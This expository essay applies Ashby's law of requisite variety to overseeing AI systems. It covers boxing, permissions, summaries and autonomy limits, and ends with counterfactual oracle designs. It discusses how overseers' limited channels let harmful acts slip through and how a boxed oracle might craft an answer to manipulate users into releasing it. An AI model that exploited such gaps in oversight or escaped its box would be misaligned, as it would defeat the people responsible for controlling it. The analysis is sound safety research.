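# Restricting what AI systems can do so that people can oversee them: boxing, permissions, interfaces and autonomy limits as variety attenuation

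## Variety, regulation and Ashby's law

People who build and deploy AI systems restrict them in a few common ways. They may run a system on an isolated computer, let it answer questions but leave every action in the world to a person, give it only the permissions its current task needs, require its requests to follow a fixed format, or stop it after a set number of steps until somebody approves the next one. Much of the reason is that the less a system can do, the less its overseers (the people responsible for its effects, with their procedures and software) have to deal with.

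That idea has an exact form in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved that a regulator with too few responses cannot hold outcomes steady against too many kinds of disturbance, a result he named the law of requisite variety. Writers on AI now use the law too. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a scheme for governing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own acts) inside companies, applies it to human oversight. But the theorem has a condition that this short summary leaves out, and it matters a good deal when the disturbance is an AI system.

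### Counting variety

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) defines the variety of a set as the number of distinguishable elements in it. The list c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve entries and a variety of three. Ashby also uses the word for the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits, so a pack of cards has a variety of 52, or 5.7 bits. Bits are convenient because the varieties of independent choices can be added instead of multiplied. Ten independent yes-or-no choices have 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits.

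A system's variety depends on who is observing it. Ashby's example is a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer close up can distinguish 64 signals, but one too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. Similarly, if two computer commands have the same effect, software that logs commands records two actions, while a person who looks only at the result sees one. Anyone who measures an AI system's variety therefore has to specify the observer.

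### The game between D and R

For Ashby, a regulator is whatever stands between the disturbances and the essential variables, the few quantities that have to stay within limits. One of his examples is a water bath under a thermostat. The essential variable is the temperature, the acceptable set of outcomes, which he writes η, is the range from 36 to 37°C, and the disturbances are cold draughts, added cold water and cold objects. Ashby says that a buyer who tests two such baths for a day should choose the one whose temperature record gives no information about what happened to it that day. A good regulator blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the essential variables.

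Ashby uses a game to work out how much a regulator can block. D, the source of disturbance, moves first by picking a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees the move and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, E. R's goal might be, for example, the outcome a.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R wins every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could just as easily force b every time, or c. In each case, D's move has no effect on the outcome.

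Ashby then gives D nine moves and leaves R with three. The order of the columns makes no difference to the game.

| D's move | γ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

No column here contains the same letter twice, so if R gives the same reply to two different moves, two different outcomes follow. Suppose R has no target and tries only to keep the number of different outcomes small. Against 1, R can play γ and get k. Because γ contains k only once, R has to change columns to get k again, playing α against 2 and β against 3. R has now used every column, so against 4 it has to reuse one, and a new outcome appears. One outcome can therefore cover at most three rows, and nine rows need at least three outcomes.

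The general proof is just as short. Let D have r moves and R have c. R's strategy assigns one column to each row, so some column serves at least r/c rows. Since no column repeats an outcome, those rows give at least r/c different outcomes. If D plays every move at least once, then

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of D ÷ variety of R.

This is a minimum, and R may not be able to reach it in a particular table. In the nine-row table, R cannot get below five outcomes, because no two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter. Five are enough, since the letters k, b, c, h and j cover all nine rows. Enough variety is necessary for regulation but does not guarantee it.

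In bits the division becomes a subtraction. With V for variety measured logarithmically and O for the outcomes,

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

When D's variety is fixed, each further bit taken off the lowest possible outcome variety costs R one more bit of responses.

### The regulator as a channel

Ashby proves the same result for disturbances that arrive continually and at random, using Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. The entropy H of a source is its average uncertainty in bits. It equals the logarithm of the number of possibilities when all are equally likely and is smaller otherwise. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about D that remains once R's move is known. The rule about columns becomes H(E | R) ≥ H(D | R), which means that once R's move is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.

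The joint uncertainty of D and R has two equal expressions:

H(D) + H(R | D) = H(R) + H(D | R).

Put H(E | R), which is no smaller, in place of H(D | R). The right-hand side turns into the joint uncertainty of R and E, which can never exceed H(R) + H(E). Rearranged, that gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R | D)].

The bracket is the part of R's variety that depends on what D did. If D's move fully determines R's reply, the bracket equals H(R) and the earlier subtraction returns. If R replies at random, the bracket is zero, and a regulator with a thousand responses does no better than one with a single response. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws a similar distinction between intrinsic variety, what a system can do, and effective variety, what it will do, and ties Ashby's law to effective variety. A thick manual of incident procedures adds intrinsic variety, but it doesn't help when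 nobody notices the incident.

In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, first published in 1958, Ashby (1991) recalls that he saw the link to Shannon's work only after he had found the law. By Shannon's tenth theorem, an extra channel that carries corrections to a noisy message can remove no more noise than the amount of information it carries. In regulation, disturbance corresponds to the noise, the regulator is the correction channel, and the message is constancy, which has zero entropy. A regulator's capacity as a channel therefore limits how much it can regulate.

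This adds time to the law. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. Ships normally stay safe at that rate, so gusts, traffic and shoals presumably require no more. By comparison, a person who approves or rejects one request a minute from an AI agent gives at most one bit per answer, or at most 480 bits in an eight-hour day, however good their judgment. *The CASE Framework* cites a related argument that audits, which check at one point in time, cannot by themselves oversee a fleet of agents that choose their own paths.

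### When one response meets many disturbances

Everything above assumes that no column of the table repeats an outcome. Ashby imposed this rule to exclude tables that make R's game too easy, and he gives an example of one. D has five moves, R has four, and the γ column reads a, a, a, a, b. If R wants a, replying γ works against the first four of D's moves. If D never plays the fifth, R can reply γ every time without knowing D's move. If the column had no repeats, replying γ to those four moves would have produced four different outcomes.

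He then repairs the law to cover such tables. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the floor falls to the variety of D divided by k times the variety of R, or in bits

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log₂ k.

Francis Heylighen and C. Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, write the last term as a constant K and attribute it to buffering, which is damping that happens without any choice by the regulator. They warn that a popular stronger version of the law, which requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances, does not hold in general. They give the counterexample of a bacterium, which can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements yet finds food and escapes poison in a complicated environment.

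AI oversight has responses like this. Here the AI system is D and its overseer is R. The table is the part of the world that both have to take as given, which here means the computers, the company and the customers. Suppose an agent looks after a small firm's files and mail, and its overseer has two responses.

| The agent's act | Block it beforehand | Restore from backup afterwards |
|---|---|---|
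| Deletes a folder | nothing happens | an hour's work lost |
| Overwrites a settings file | nothing happens | a short outage |
| Mails the customer list to a stranger | nothing happens | the list is out for good |

Ashby's rule holds in the right-hand column and fails completely in the left-hand one, where refusal and the off switch both belong. An overseer who can stop any act before it takes effect needs only one response, however many acts the agent has, and the law does not rule this out.

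An off switch has two limitations as a means of oversight. First, the overseer has to use it in time. Ashby's game assumes that the regulator, R, finishes its move before the outcome starts to form, and he says that this kind of regulation is impossible otherwise. Once the customer list is gone, the switch can't prevent the loss. Second, people deploy agents to do useful work, so the overseer has to refuse harmful acts and let the others pass. That takes only two responses, or one bit per act, but it also takes the ability to tell harmful acts from harmless ones, which a count of responses doesn't measure. Ashby distinguishes a shortage of information, as when a driver can't see through a rain-covered windscreen, from a shortage of possible responses, as when a rudder is stuck. An overseer with an off switch is able to respond but may have very little of the information needed to decide when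 to use it.

Recent writing on AI often uses the stronger version. *The CASE Framework* requires the variety of responses to match the variety of disturbances. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies the law to the agent's own task, infers that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance. Both claims hold for tables without repeats, but they fail where one response, such as a brake, works against every disturbance.

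### A shortfall and three ways to close it

Suppose an agent has 1,024 distinguishable acts, its overseer has 16 responses, and no response brings two acts to the same outcome. The overseer must then use some response for at least 64 acts, which lead to 64 different outcomes. In bits, the minimum variety of outcomes is 10 − 4 = 6. If the overseer can accept only 20 outcomes, at least 44 unacceptable ones will occur once the agent has used all its acts, however well the overseer chooses its responses. If the agent is limited to 16 acts, the minimum falls to one outcome. Whether the overseer can achieve that minimum, and whether the single outcome would be a good one, depends on which outcome each combination of act and response produces.

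Ashby lists three ways out for a regulator that faces too many disturbances. First, the overseer can acquire more responses, and 1,024 of them would also reduce the minimum number of outcomes to one. Extra staff, better software and other AI systems that review the first can all add responses, which cyberneticians call amplification. Second, the overseer can accept 64 outcomes, a solution Ashby calls "somewhat trivial". Third, the disturbances can turn out to be fewer than they seemed. Each bit gained in one of these ways is one bit less needed from the other two, so an overseer might combine 256 acts with 32 responses and 8 acceptable outcomes.

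Ashby takes the table as given, so his list leaves out an option that his own earlier correction to the law allows. The firm in the example could also arrange for each response to bring 64 different acts to the same outcome, and 16 responses would then be enough in principle for all 1,024 acts. Backups partly achieve this for deletions, but not for letters already in the post.

In Ashby's account of the third way, the regulator mostly discovers that the disturbances are fewer, rather than reducing them. His example is an ecologist or economist facing a huge system, who cannot make the weather vary less but may find that its components move together, so that their real variety is smaller than first estimated. Ashby calls this a constraint, and where R's capacity is fixed he regards discovering one as the regulator's only hope.

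An overseer can look for constraints in an AI system's behaviour. If an agent with 1,024 possible acts has only ever used 30, and always the same 30 in the same circumstances, its variety in practice is small. Much everyday trust in AI systems rests on such regularities. But a constraint found this way holds only as long as the system keeps behaving as it did, and a new task, a hostile user or a different model may end it. The overseer can also impose a constraint by taking away the tool or permission that an act requires. Boxing, permissions, interfaces and autonomy limits attenuate variety in this second way, which resembles the passive defence of a shell more than the active defence of a fencer.

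Ashby tells a story that shows how far a person can take variety attenuation. A prisoner's wife wants to send him a cup of coffee, and the warder suspects that the couple have agreed on a code. The message might depend on whether the coffee is sweetened, so the warder adds sugar and tells the prisoner he has done so. It might depend on whether there is a spoon, so he removes the spoon. She might send tea instead, but the canteen has only coffee at that hour. Each of these restrictions reduces a set of possibilities to one, and a set with one member can't carry a message. The warder can block the message without knowing the code, but only if he thinks of every feature of the cup that could vary.

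### Is it a law at all?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argues that Ashby's law is "a limited tautology" rather than a general law. He says that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may overlook options when they design a controller. He accepts that it offers one strategy among others for certain control situations.

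Critics are right that the law is a tautology in the sense that every theorem is one, and Ashby anticipated the objection. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", and he compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square but three cannot. He thought it trite in simple cases. For example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

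A theorem like this can still rule things out, provided someone has shown that its conditions hold. Suppose the overseers of an agent have established that it has 1,024 acts with distinct consequences, that they have 16 responses, and that no response merges those consequences. They then know in advance that better training, a new rota or a clearer dashboard will not reduce the number of possible outcomes below 64 unless it adds a response or merges some consequences. Ashby stresses that this limit holds however the regulator, R, is organised internally.

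The conditions are facts about a particular deployment, and the theorem does not supply them. Somebody has to find out how many of the agent's acts differ in ways that matter, and how many of those acts each response brings to the same outcome. They also have to check that the overseer notices an act before its effects arrive, and decide which outcomes are acceptable. A number derived from the law is only as reliable as this information. Ashby himself was not always strict about this. He claimed that Hitler's control over Germany, as a power of regulation, amounted to "just 1 man-power", and left the claim to be tested in the future. The figure follows only if no order from the dictator could bring many disturbances to the same outcome, and Ashby gave no table of outcomes to show this.

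The bacterium is an obvious candidate for a phenomenon that contradicts Ashby's law, but it contradicts only the stronger version. The form with k accommodates it but requires measuring one more quantity. Part of the trouble comes from how later writers have used the law. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of a 1968 paper by Ashby, finds that many references to the law have only a tenuous connection with what he wrote or distort it, and so it refers readers to the original.

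Dewhurst's remark about missed options is the one worth remembering. A firm that believes the stronger version will compare the number of transfers its payment agent could make with the number of reviewers it has, and conclude that it must hire more people or take away the agent's access. It may never consider holding every outgoing payment for a day. With that delay, reviewers can use a single response, cancelling, to stop any bad transfer they spot in time, and the agent can still do everything it could before.

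## What it means to attenuate an AI system's variety

Most restrictions on AI systems take away some of what the system can do, and cyberneticians would say that they attenuate its variety. Some restrictions take nothing away, such as a one-day hold on every payment an agent makes. Attenuating variety means reducing how much of it reaches some place, so the term is exact only when that place is named. It may be the regulator, who then has less to notice and respond to, or the essential variables, which then have less pushing them out of range. A measure that reduces the variety reaching one often does the same for the other, but not always.

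### The shell and the fencer

Ashby describes two extreme ways in which an animal can keep danger from its vital parts. A tortoise's shell takes the impacts, blows and bites, so almost none of their variety reaches the soft tissue inside. Tree bark, a seal's blubber and the human skull work in the same way. A fencer without armour relies only on skill, watching his opponent, working out which thrust is coming and meeting it with a parry that fits. If he parries well, his blood volume after the duel is about what it would have been had he not fought. Ashby treats the two defences as fundamentally the same, because each stops the variety of the attacks before it reaches essential variables such as blood volume.

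The tortoise needs no information about what is biting it, whereas the fencer needs a lot of information quickly. A good defence lets information flow freely to his eyes and brain and only stops it from reaching his blood.

An overseer who reviews each request from an AI agent is limited by their speed, attention and knowledge at that moment. If the overseer never connects the agent to the firm's bank account, nobody has to watch for bad payments, because the agent can't make any. But a restriction like this protects only against the actions its builder thought to block. An agent without a bank connection may still be able to write to a customer and ask for money, so somebody still has to review its messages.

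### Attenuators and amplifiers

In *The Viable System Model*, the management scientist Stafford Beer (1989) recounts how he brought the law of requisite variety into business. As production controller of a steelworks, he saw that a market generates more variety than a plant's managers can contain. He took the law to mean that managers must attenuate the market's variety, amplify their own, or do both. Selling steel rod in twenty listed sizes, rather than cutting it to any length, attenuates the variety of what customers can order. Giving a foreman authority to settle complaints amplifies the director's ability to respond to them.

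Beer applied the law to the parties themselves, to the channels between them, and to what he called transducers, which translate a message as it crosses a boundary. Ashby had doubts about applying it to the parties, so Beer argued the point with an example from Ashby's own profession, psychiatry. Psychiatrists have a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so the extra names don't help them manage a patient's illness. An incident system with five hundred categories has the same defect if the overseer can only pause the agent or let it run.

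*The CASE Framework* expresses this kind of balancing as an inequality that an auditor could test: the human team's variety, multiplied by the gain from its tools, must be at least as large as the agents' peak variety. A team that can handle 50 situations unaided and faces 10,000 would need a gain of 200. Halving the agents' variety would reduce the required gain to 100. The inequality relies on the stronger version of the law, which fails where one response can handle many disturbances, but it puts amplification and attenuation on one scale. Applying it also requires deciding what counts as gain. A control that lets one person halt a hundred agents clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a program that condenses a hundred reports into one does.

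In *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?*, Schwaninger and Ott state Beer's idea more formally. They distinguish eigen-variety, the variety of one's own side, from hetero-variety, the variety of the other side, and define attenuation and amplification as actions that change either one on a numerical scale. For an overseer, the available responses make up the eigen-variety and the agent's acts make up the hetero-variety.

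Schwaninger and Ott give the example of a catering business whose manager has eleven matters to settle, with four options for each on average. That makes 4¹¹, or 4,194,304, possible businesses. If the manager fixes the price level, sales channels, region and competition in advance, 4⁷, or 16,384, remain. The variety falls from 22 bits to 14, two for each matter fixed. Fixing all eleven leaves a single design, a value they call merely theoretical because a firm with so narrow a profile could hardly succeed.

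The arithmetic is sound, but the definition is loose in a way that matters for AI. Ashby held that variety depends on the observer. Schwaninger and Ott go further and place it in the observer's mind, so their list of ways to attenuate a market includes modelling and segmenting it, which don't change the customers. They also repeat Beer's remark that the ultimate attenuator is "sheer ignorance". A firm can often overlook some customers without much harm, because they will buy elsewhere, but an AI system's actions still happen when its overseer overlooks them.

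### Restriction, filtering and disposition

Suppose an agent answers a shop's customer mail and can issue refunds, and the owner can no longer keep track of the refunds. She can take away the refund tool, or read a program's daily summary instead of the full log. She can also instruct the agent, or ask its developer to train it, to refund only faulty goods. Each of these makes her work easier, and Beer's vocabulary covers them all.

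| The owner's measure | Acts the agent can take | Acts it tends to take | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the refund tool | fewer | fewer | fewer kinds of act |
| Replaces the log with a summary | as before | as before | less detail |
| Instructs the agent to refund only faulty goods | as before | fewer | fewer kinds of act |

Removing the tool restricts what the system can do. The summary filters what the overseer sees. The instruction changes what the system tends to do, making some acts rarer but not impossible. In the notation of the law, D is a list of acts, each with a probability. A restriction removes acts from the list. An instruction or a round of training shifts the probabilities, so that the entropy H(D) falls while the list stays the same length. A summary changes neither the list nor the probabilities.

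A change in what a system is inclined to do can easily be mistaken for a restriction on what it can do. Schwaninger and Ott describe an idealised factory, borrowed from Beer, that takes in clean water upstream and discharges dirty water downstream. They suggest that, instead of spending years on prohibitions and inspections, a regulator could swap the pipes so that the factory draws its water from below its own outlet and takes in any poison it releases. They put the factory's variety at nearly unlimited before the change and at about one after it. But the owners can still discharge whatever they like. They have only lost any reason to, and if they find another source of clean water, the old variety returns at once. The figure of one describes what the owners will probably do, and it depends on a guess about their interests.

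### What a summary changes

An overseer who works from a summary can tailor a response to an act only as far as the summary distinguishes that act from others. Call the summary S. In the law for random disturbances, what a regulator can subtract from H(D) is the part of its own variety that depends on the disturbance. With a summary in between, that part can be no larger than H(S), and it can be no larger than H(R) in any case. On a table where no response brings two acts to the same outcome,

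H(E) ≥ H(D) − min[H(S), H(R)].

Beer's psychiatrists are limited by H(R), since they have more diagnoses than treatments, whereas an overseer with a coarse dashboard is limited by H(S). Suppose an agent has 1,024 equally likely acts and its overseer has 1,024 responses, but she sees only a status light with four colours. The entropy of the outcomes can't fall below 10 − 2 = 8 bits, although with full information the minimum would be zero. The light makes her job much easier without changing the agent's acts, but at least in theory it also makes her a worse regulator than she could have been.

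A summary leaves out some of what a raw log contains, but nobody can take in all of a ten-thousand-line log. A good summary can therefore leave a person better informed than the log would. It keeps the distinctions she needs in order to act, as one of Ashby's exercises shows. A butler expects one of three guests and has only whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. Sherry suits both men, so the butler needs to know only whether the guest is Mrs B.

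A summary may safely merge acts that call for the same response. Somebody has to know in advance which acts those are, which is hard when an agent finds its own way through a task. "Twelve emails sent" could cover eleven letters to suppliers and one that gives away the customer list. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on evidence for the oversight of AI agents, similarly argues that a regulator can hold a legal condition steady only if somebody can measure it, sense it through some channel, connect it to a decision rule and tie it to an intervention. A record can't serve as that channel if nobody can read the legally decisive fact from it. If the law depends on whether a customer consented, for example, a log that shows only that a message went out is useless for this purpose, even if it is otherwise complete.

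A high rate of correct reports does not show that a summary is informative. Ashby, following Shannon, imagines that a telegraph line has been cut and the recipient tosses a coin for each symbol instead. The recipient gets about half of them right but learns nothing. If an agent does harm once in a thousand acts, a status light that always shows green is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but the overseer learns nothing from it either.

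Beer's model includes a safeguard he called the algedonic channel, after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. *The CASE Framework* describes it as carrying a signal of severity past the management hierarchy, unfiltered, to somebody accountable. The channel is worth having, but whoever or whatever raises the signal must first recognise an act as serious.

Software between the agent and the overseer may reduce the danger as well as the overseer's load if it does more than summarise. Schwaninger and Ott give the example of an online business whose market produces 500,000 transactions. The firm doesn't need to attend to 490,000 of them, its staff settle 9,700 of the other 10,000, and 300 persistent errors reach the management. (These are numbers of cases. Ashby uses "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable kinds of case, which may be much smaller.) The management's load is small because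 other people solved the problems. If the staff had closed the 9,700 complaints without reading them, the management would still have received 300, but 9,700 customers would have got no help. Whether a tool that shortens an overseer's queue also reduces the danger therefore depends on what happens to the cases it removes.

### What a system can do and what it will do

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses a heating system to explain the difference between intrinsic and effective variety. Intrinsic variety is what the system can do, including how much heat it can deliver and how often it can measure the temperature. A system that measured the temperature once a year would lack variety in time, however powerful its boiler. If somebody has configured a powerful boiler never to run at full output, the system's effective variety is smaller than its intrinsic variety. Only effective variety counts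 for a regulator, because heat that the boiler never delivers can't warm the room during a blizzard.

The paper distinguishes intrinsic from effective variety for the controller's own equipment, and applying the distinction to the AI system being overseen is a further step. An agent's intrinsic variety is its action space. Its effective variety is the set of actions that its training, instructions and circumstances lead it to use, which is what the overseer has to deal with at any one time. It is cautious to count only the effective variety of the overseer, because unused responses don't help it control the agent. For the agent, it is cautious to count intrinsic variety, because the agent may later take actions it doesn't use now, and its effective variety can't be determined from a configuration file.

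An agent can have many possible acts and still have low entropy. Suppose an agent has 1,024 possible acts. In 99.9 per cent of cases it chooses among 16 ordinary ones, all equally likely, and otherwise it picks at random from the other 1,008. Its entropy is about 4.02 bits, while an agent that has only the 16 ordinary acts has exactly 4 bits. Measured by entropy, the first agent's good behaviour reduces its variety almost as much as a restriction to those 16 acts would. Yet at 10,000 acts a day, the first agent takes about ten unusual ones and the restricted agent takes none. Entropy is an average, so rare acts hardly affect it. If one unusual act could be ruinous, the overseer should pay more attention to the number of possible acts than to the entropy.

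Disposition can still do things that restriction can't, because an instruction can depend on facts that no permission system can read. "Refund only faulty goods" separates two payments that look identical to the software that executes them, and a restriction would have to allow both or forbid both. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that enforcing alignment between a higher system and the ones beneath it usually lowers their effective variety. Its example is a delivery company, which rarely wants its drivers to have unlimited discretion. The company uses constraints, but also incentives such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target, which still leave drivers able to take a slower route.

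The two also need different evidence. The shop owner can confirm that the refund tool is gone by checking the agent's permissions, provided that the software enforces them. To judge whether the agent will follow the instruction, she has only its past conduct. The paper argues that the goals of people and organisations often shift when they gain variety, because things that were unthinkable come within reach, as happens when somebody becomes rich. If this is also true of AI systems, which the paper doesn't test, then good conduct under tight restrictions is weak evidence of how a system will behave once they are lifted.

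### Counting acts

Restrictions are the easiest of the three to quantify. Suppose an agent has ten tools that take no parameters, such as "run the tests" or "restart the server", and can take twenty steps. Each step multiplies the number of possible sequences by ten, so there are 10²⁰ sequences, or about 66 bits. Removing seven of the tools leaves 3²⁰ sequences, about 3.5 billion, or 32 bits.

An agent might have one tool that accepts any 200-character command, as a computer's command line does. The standard character set for English text has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so a single call can take 95²⁰⁰ forms, a variety of about 1,314 bits.

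| What the agent may do | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed tools, 20 steps | about 3.5 billion | 32 |
| Ten fixed tools, 20 steps | 10²⁰ | 66 |
| One command of 10 characters | about 6 × 10¹⁹ | 66 |
| One command of 200 characters | about 3.5 × 10³⁹⁵ | 1,314 |

The figure of 1,314 bits is an upper limit, since nearly all of those 95²⁰⁰ strings are gibberish that would only produce an error message. But telling a Unix machine to write some text into a file takes only nine characters, which leaves 191 for the text, so commands of this one harmless sort already amount to more than 1,200 bits.

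When an agent chooses one of several channels at each step, the channel that allows the most acts largely determines the agent's variety in bits. With m channels, the number of possible acts is the sum of what each allows, which is at most m times the largest. The total therefore exceeds the largest channel by at most log₂ m bits, or 3.3 bits for ten channels. An overseer who takes nine fixed tools away from an agent but leaves it the command line has removed nine possibilities out of some 10³⁹⁵. The catering business differed because its manager had to decide all eleven matters together, so their varieties multiplied, and because the matters were about the same size. When one channel allows far more acts than the others, restricting the others barely reduces the total until that channel is restricted too.

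Limiting the command to 100 characters removes 657 bits of variety, far more than removing every fixed tool could. At ten characters, a single call has 66 bits, the same as the ten-tool agent has over its whole run. But the agent can still type "rm -rf ~", which is eight characters long and deletes all the user's own files on a Unix machine.

### Acts and consequences

That command shows that the variety of an agent's actions can differ from the variety of their consequences. Only the consequences matter to the essential variables, and there can be far fewer of them than actions. Suppose each of the ten fixed tools flips one of ten switches. After twenty steps only the final pattern counts, and flipping a switch twice undoes it. The 10²⁰ possible sequences lead to just 512 patterns, or 9 bits instead of 66, because an even number of flips always changes an even number of switches. Inspecting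 the switches at the end would take an overseer far less work than answering every sequence separately, and it is enough unless something harmful can happen along the way.

An agent with few possible actions can also have many possible effects. If an agent can only choose whether to press a button that publishes whatever draft is on the server, pressing it has as many possible results as there are drafts. The variety of consequences can come from the agent's surroundings as well as from the agent itself, so an overseer can't infer the number of consequences from the number of buttons.

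Variety measures how much an overseer has to tell apart and respond to, not how bad the outcomes are. An AI system that controls only a valve with two settings, closed and open, has one bit of variety, less than almost any software in use. If the open setting releases poison gas over a town, nobody would call the system safe. It is still easy to oversee, because a reliable lock deals with it completely and the overseer doesn't need a team of analysts to decide when to apply it. Removing the open setting reduces the variety by only one bit but eliminates all of the danger. Ashby's scheme specifies which outcomes are acceptable separately, in the set η.

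The other device is a text editor. A page of 2,000 characters can take 95²⁰⁰⁰ forms, which is about 13,140 bits of variety, far more than the valve has. As long as the file only sits on a disk, none of those pages affects the essential variables. A firm that limited the agent to fifty approved phrases would remove thousands of bits of variety and make the editor nearly useless without protecting anyone.

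The two cases support a more careful definition. A restriction attenuates an AI system's variety, in the sense that matters for safety, when it reduces the number of distinct results outside η that the system can bring about, or the number of those results that the overseer can't respond to in time. The number of bits of action it removes is at best a rough measure of this.

Even so, the editor is harmless only as long as nothing acts on the text, and people or other programs may do so. Suppose the same agent also has a button that runs the file it has just written. A reviewer who examined the two tools separately could reasonably approve both, because the button has one setting and the editor can change only a page. Together they work like a command line that accepts up to 2,000 characters. The bound on the sum of the channels holds for any single step, but the agent needs two steps, one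 to write the program and one to run it.

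## Boxed systems and systems that only answer questions

The strictest way to stop an agent from combining its tools dangerously is to give it almost no tools. Boxing isolates a system so that it affects the world only through a few chosen channels, such as a single screen. A tool-only system returns answers or analyses, and people carry out every action. Writers on AI safety use the term "oracle" for a system that can only answer questions.

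### How tight a box can be

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the limiting case of boxing, in which builders create an AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing inside affect anything outside. They would observe it there and let it out only once they judged it safe. He called this ideal leakproof and concluded that it was "impossible, or at least pointless", because observing the simulation already lets information out and a system that nobody observes is of no use.

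In Ashby's terms, a perfectly leakproof system has only one possible effect on the outside world, so its variety is zero bits, the same as a computer without power. If its owners ask it one yes-or-no question and act on the answer, up to one bit gets out, and the effects include whatever follows from their decision. A useful box therefore has to let some information out, and its builders have to decide how much and what it can reach.

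Chalmers's condition also covers information going in. A system that has read human writing can model its readers and work out how to influence them. He therefore advised builders to reveal as little as possible about themselves and to avoid design quirks suggesting that someone made the simulated world. Today's language models fail this condition because developers train them on large amounts of human text. Chalmers did not expect any box to hold a system far more intelligent than people, but he thought boxes were worth using for earlier systems. Overseers could open those boxes in stages, beginning with limited communication.

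*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines physical, informational and motivational ways to control an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Physical measures include a locked room, a computer without a network connection and a switch that cuts the power. Informational measures restrict what the system can learn and send out, for example by limiting the length of its answers. Motivational measures shape the system's goals so that it has no reason to misuse whatever access it still has.

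Physical and informational measures restrict what a system can do, while motivational measures change what it tends to do, which is harder to verify. "Thinking Inside the Box" (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Two later designs, both from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), restrict an oracle in different ways. The paper uses a deliberately pessimistic model in which the oracle can give either an ordinary answer or an answer *e* that leads its users to release it. Release earns the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward always gives *e*. The counterfactual oracle earns no reward for giving *e*, and the low-bandwidth oracle cannot give it.

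### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

If users shut an oracle down before anybody read its answer, it would have nothing to gain from manipulating them, but nothing to gain from answering well either. Armstrong and O'Rourke get round this by occasionally hiding an answer from everyone and scoring only that one. Each question goes through these steps:

1. Somebody asks for a quantity F that a machine can later measure, such as a company's share price in three months.
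2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. With a small probability, a random process triggers an erasure event, E, which hides the answer.
4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read o.
5. If E happens, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system waits until it can measure F, compares F with o and gives the oracle its reward.

The reward is I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 always scores −25. An answer of 10 scores 0 half the time and −100 the other half, which averages −50.

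Since the oracle always scores zero when people read its answer, only the cases where the answer is erased affect its choice. Its best answer is E(F | E), the value F would have on average if nobody read the answer. A message that talks users into releasing the oracle scores zero if they read it and poorly if it is erased.

To test the idea, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the predictions, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When a prediction was published, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6, and was predicted to earn 6, earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on predictions nobody saw but not on published ones, where even a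 perfect counterfactual oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19.

An oracle rewarded on its published answers could be more accurate. For the same company, it could predict a profit of 10.5, and the profit would then be exactly 10.5, because 70 per cent of 6 is 4.2, 60 per cent of 10.5 is 6.3, and these add up to 10.5. Publishing the forecast would have raised the profit by three quarters. The counterfactual design gives up this accuracy to remove the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies.

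How much this limits the system's usefulness depends on the question. A town that asks about floods wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, so that it can prevent the damage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about warnings in general, arguing that they should become self-negating prophecies. It also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the planning world, the model the system uses to work out its answer, so no real answer has to go unread.

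In the original design, the oracle learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, 500 scored examples take about 50,000 questions. Users can ask only questions that a machine can score later. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, they must test it whenever the answer is erased. They also mustn't put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

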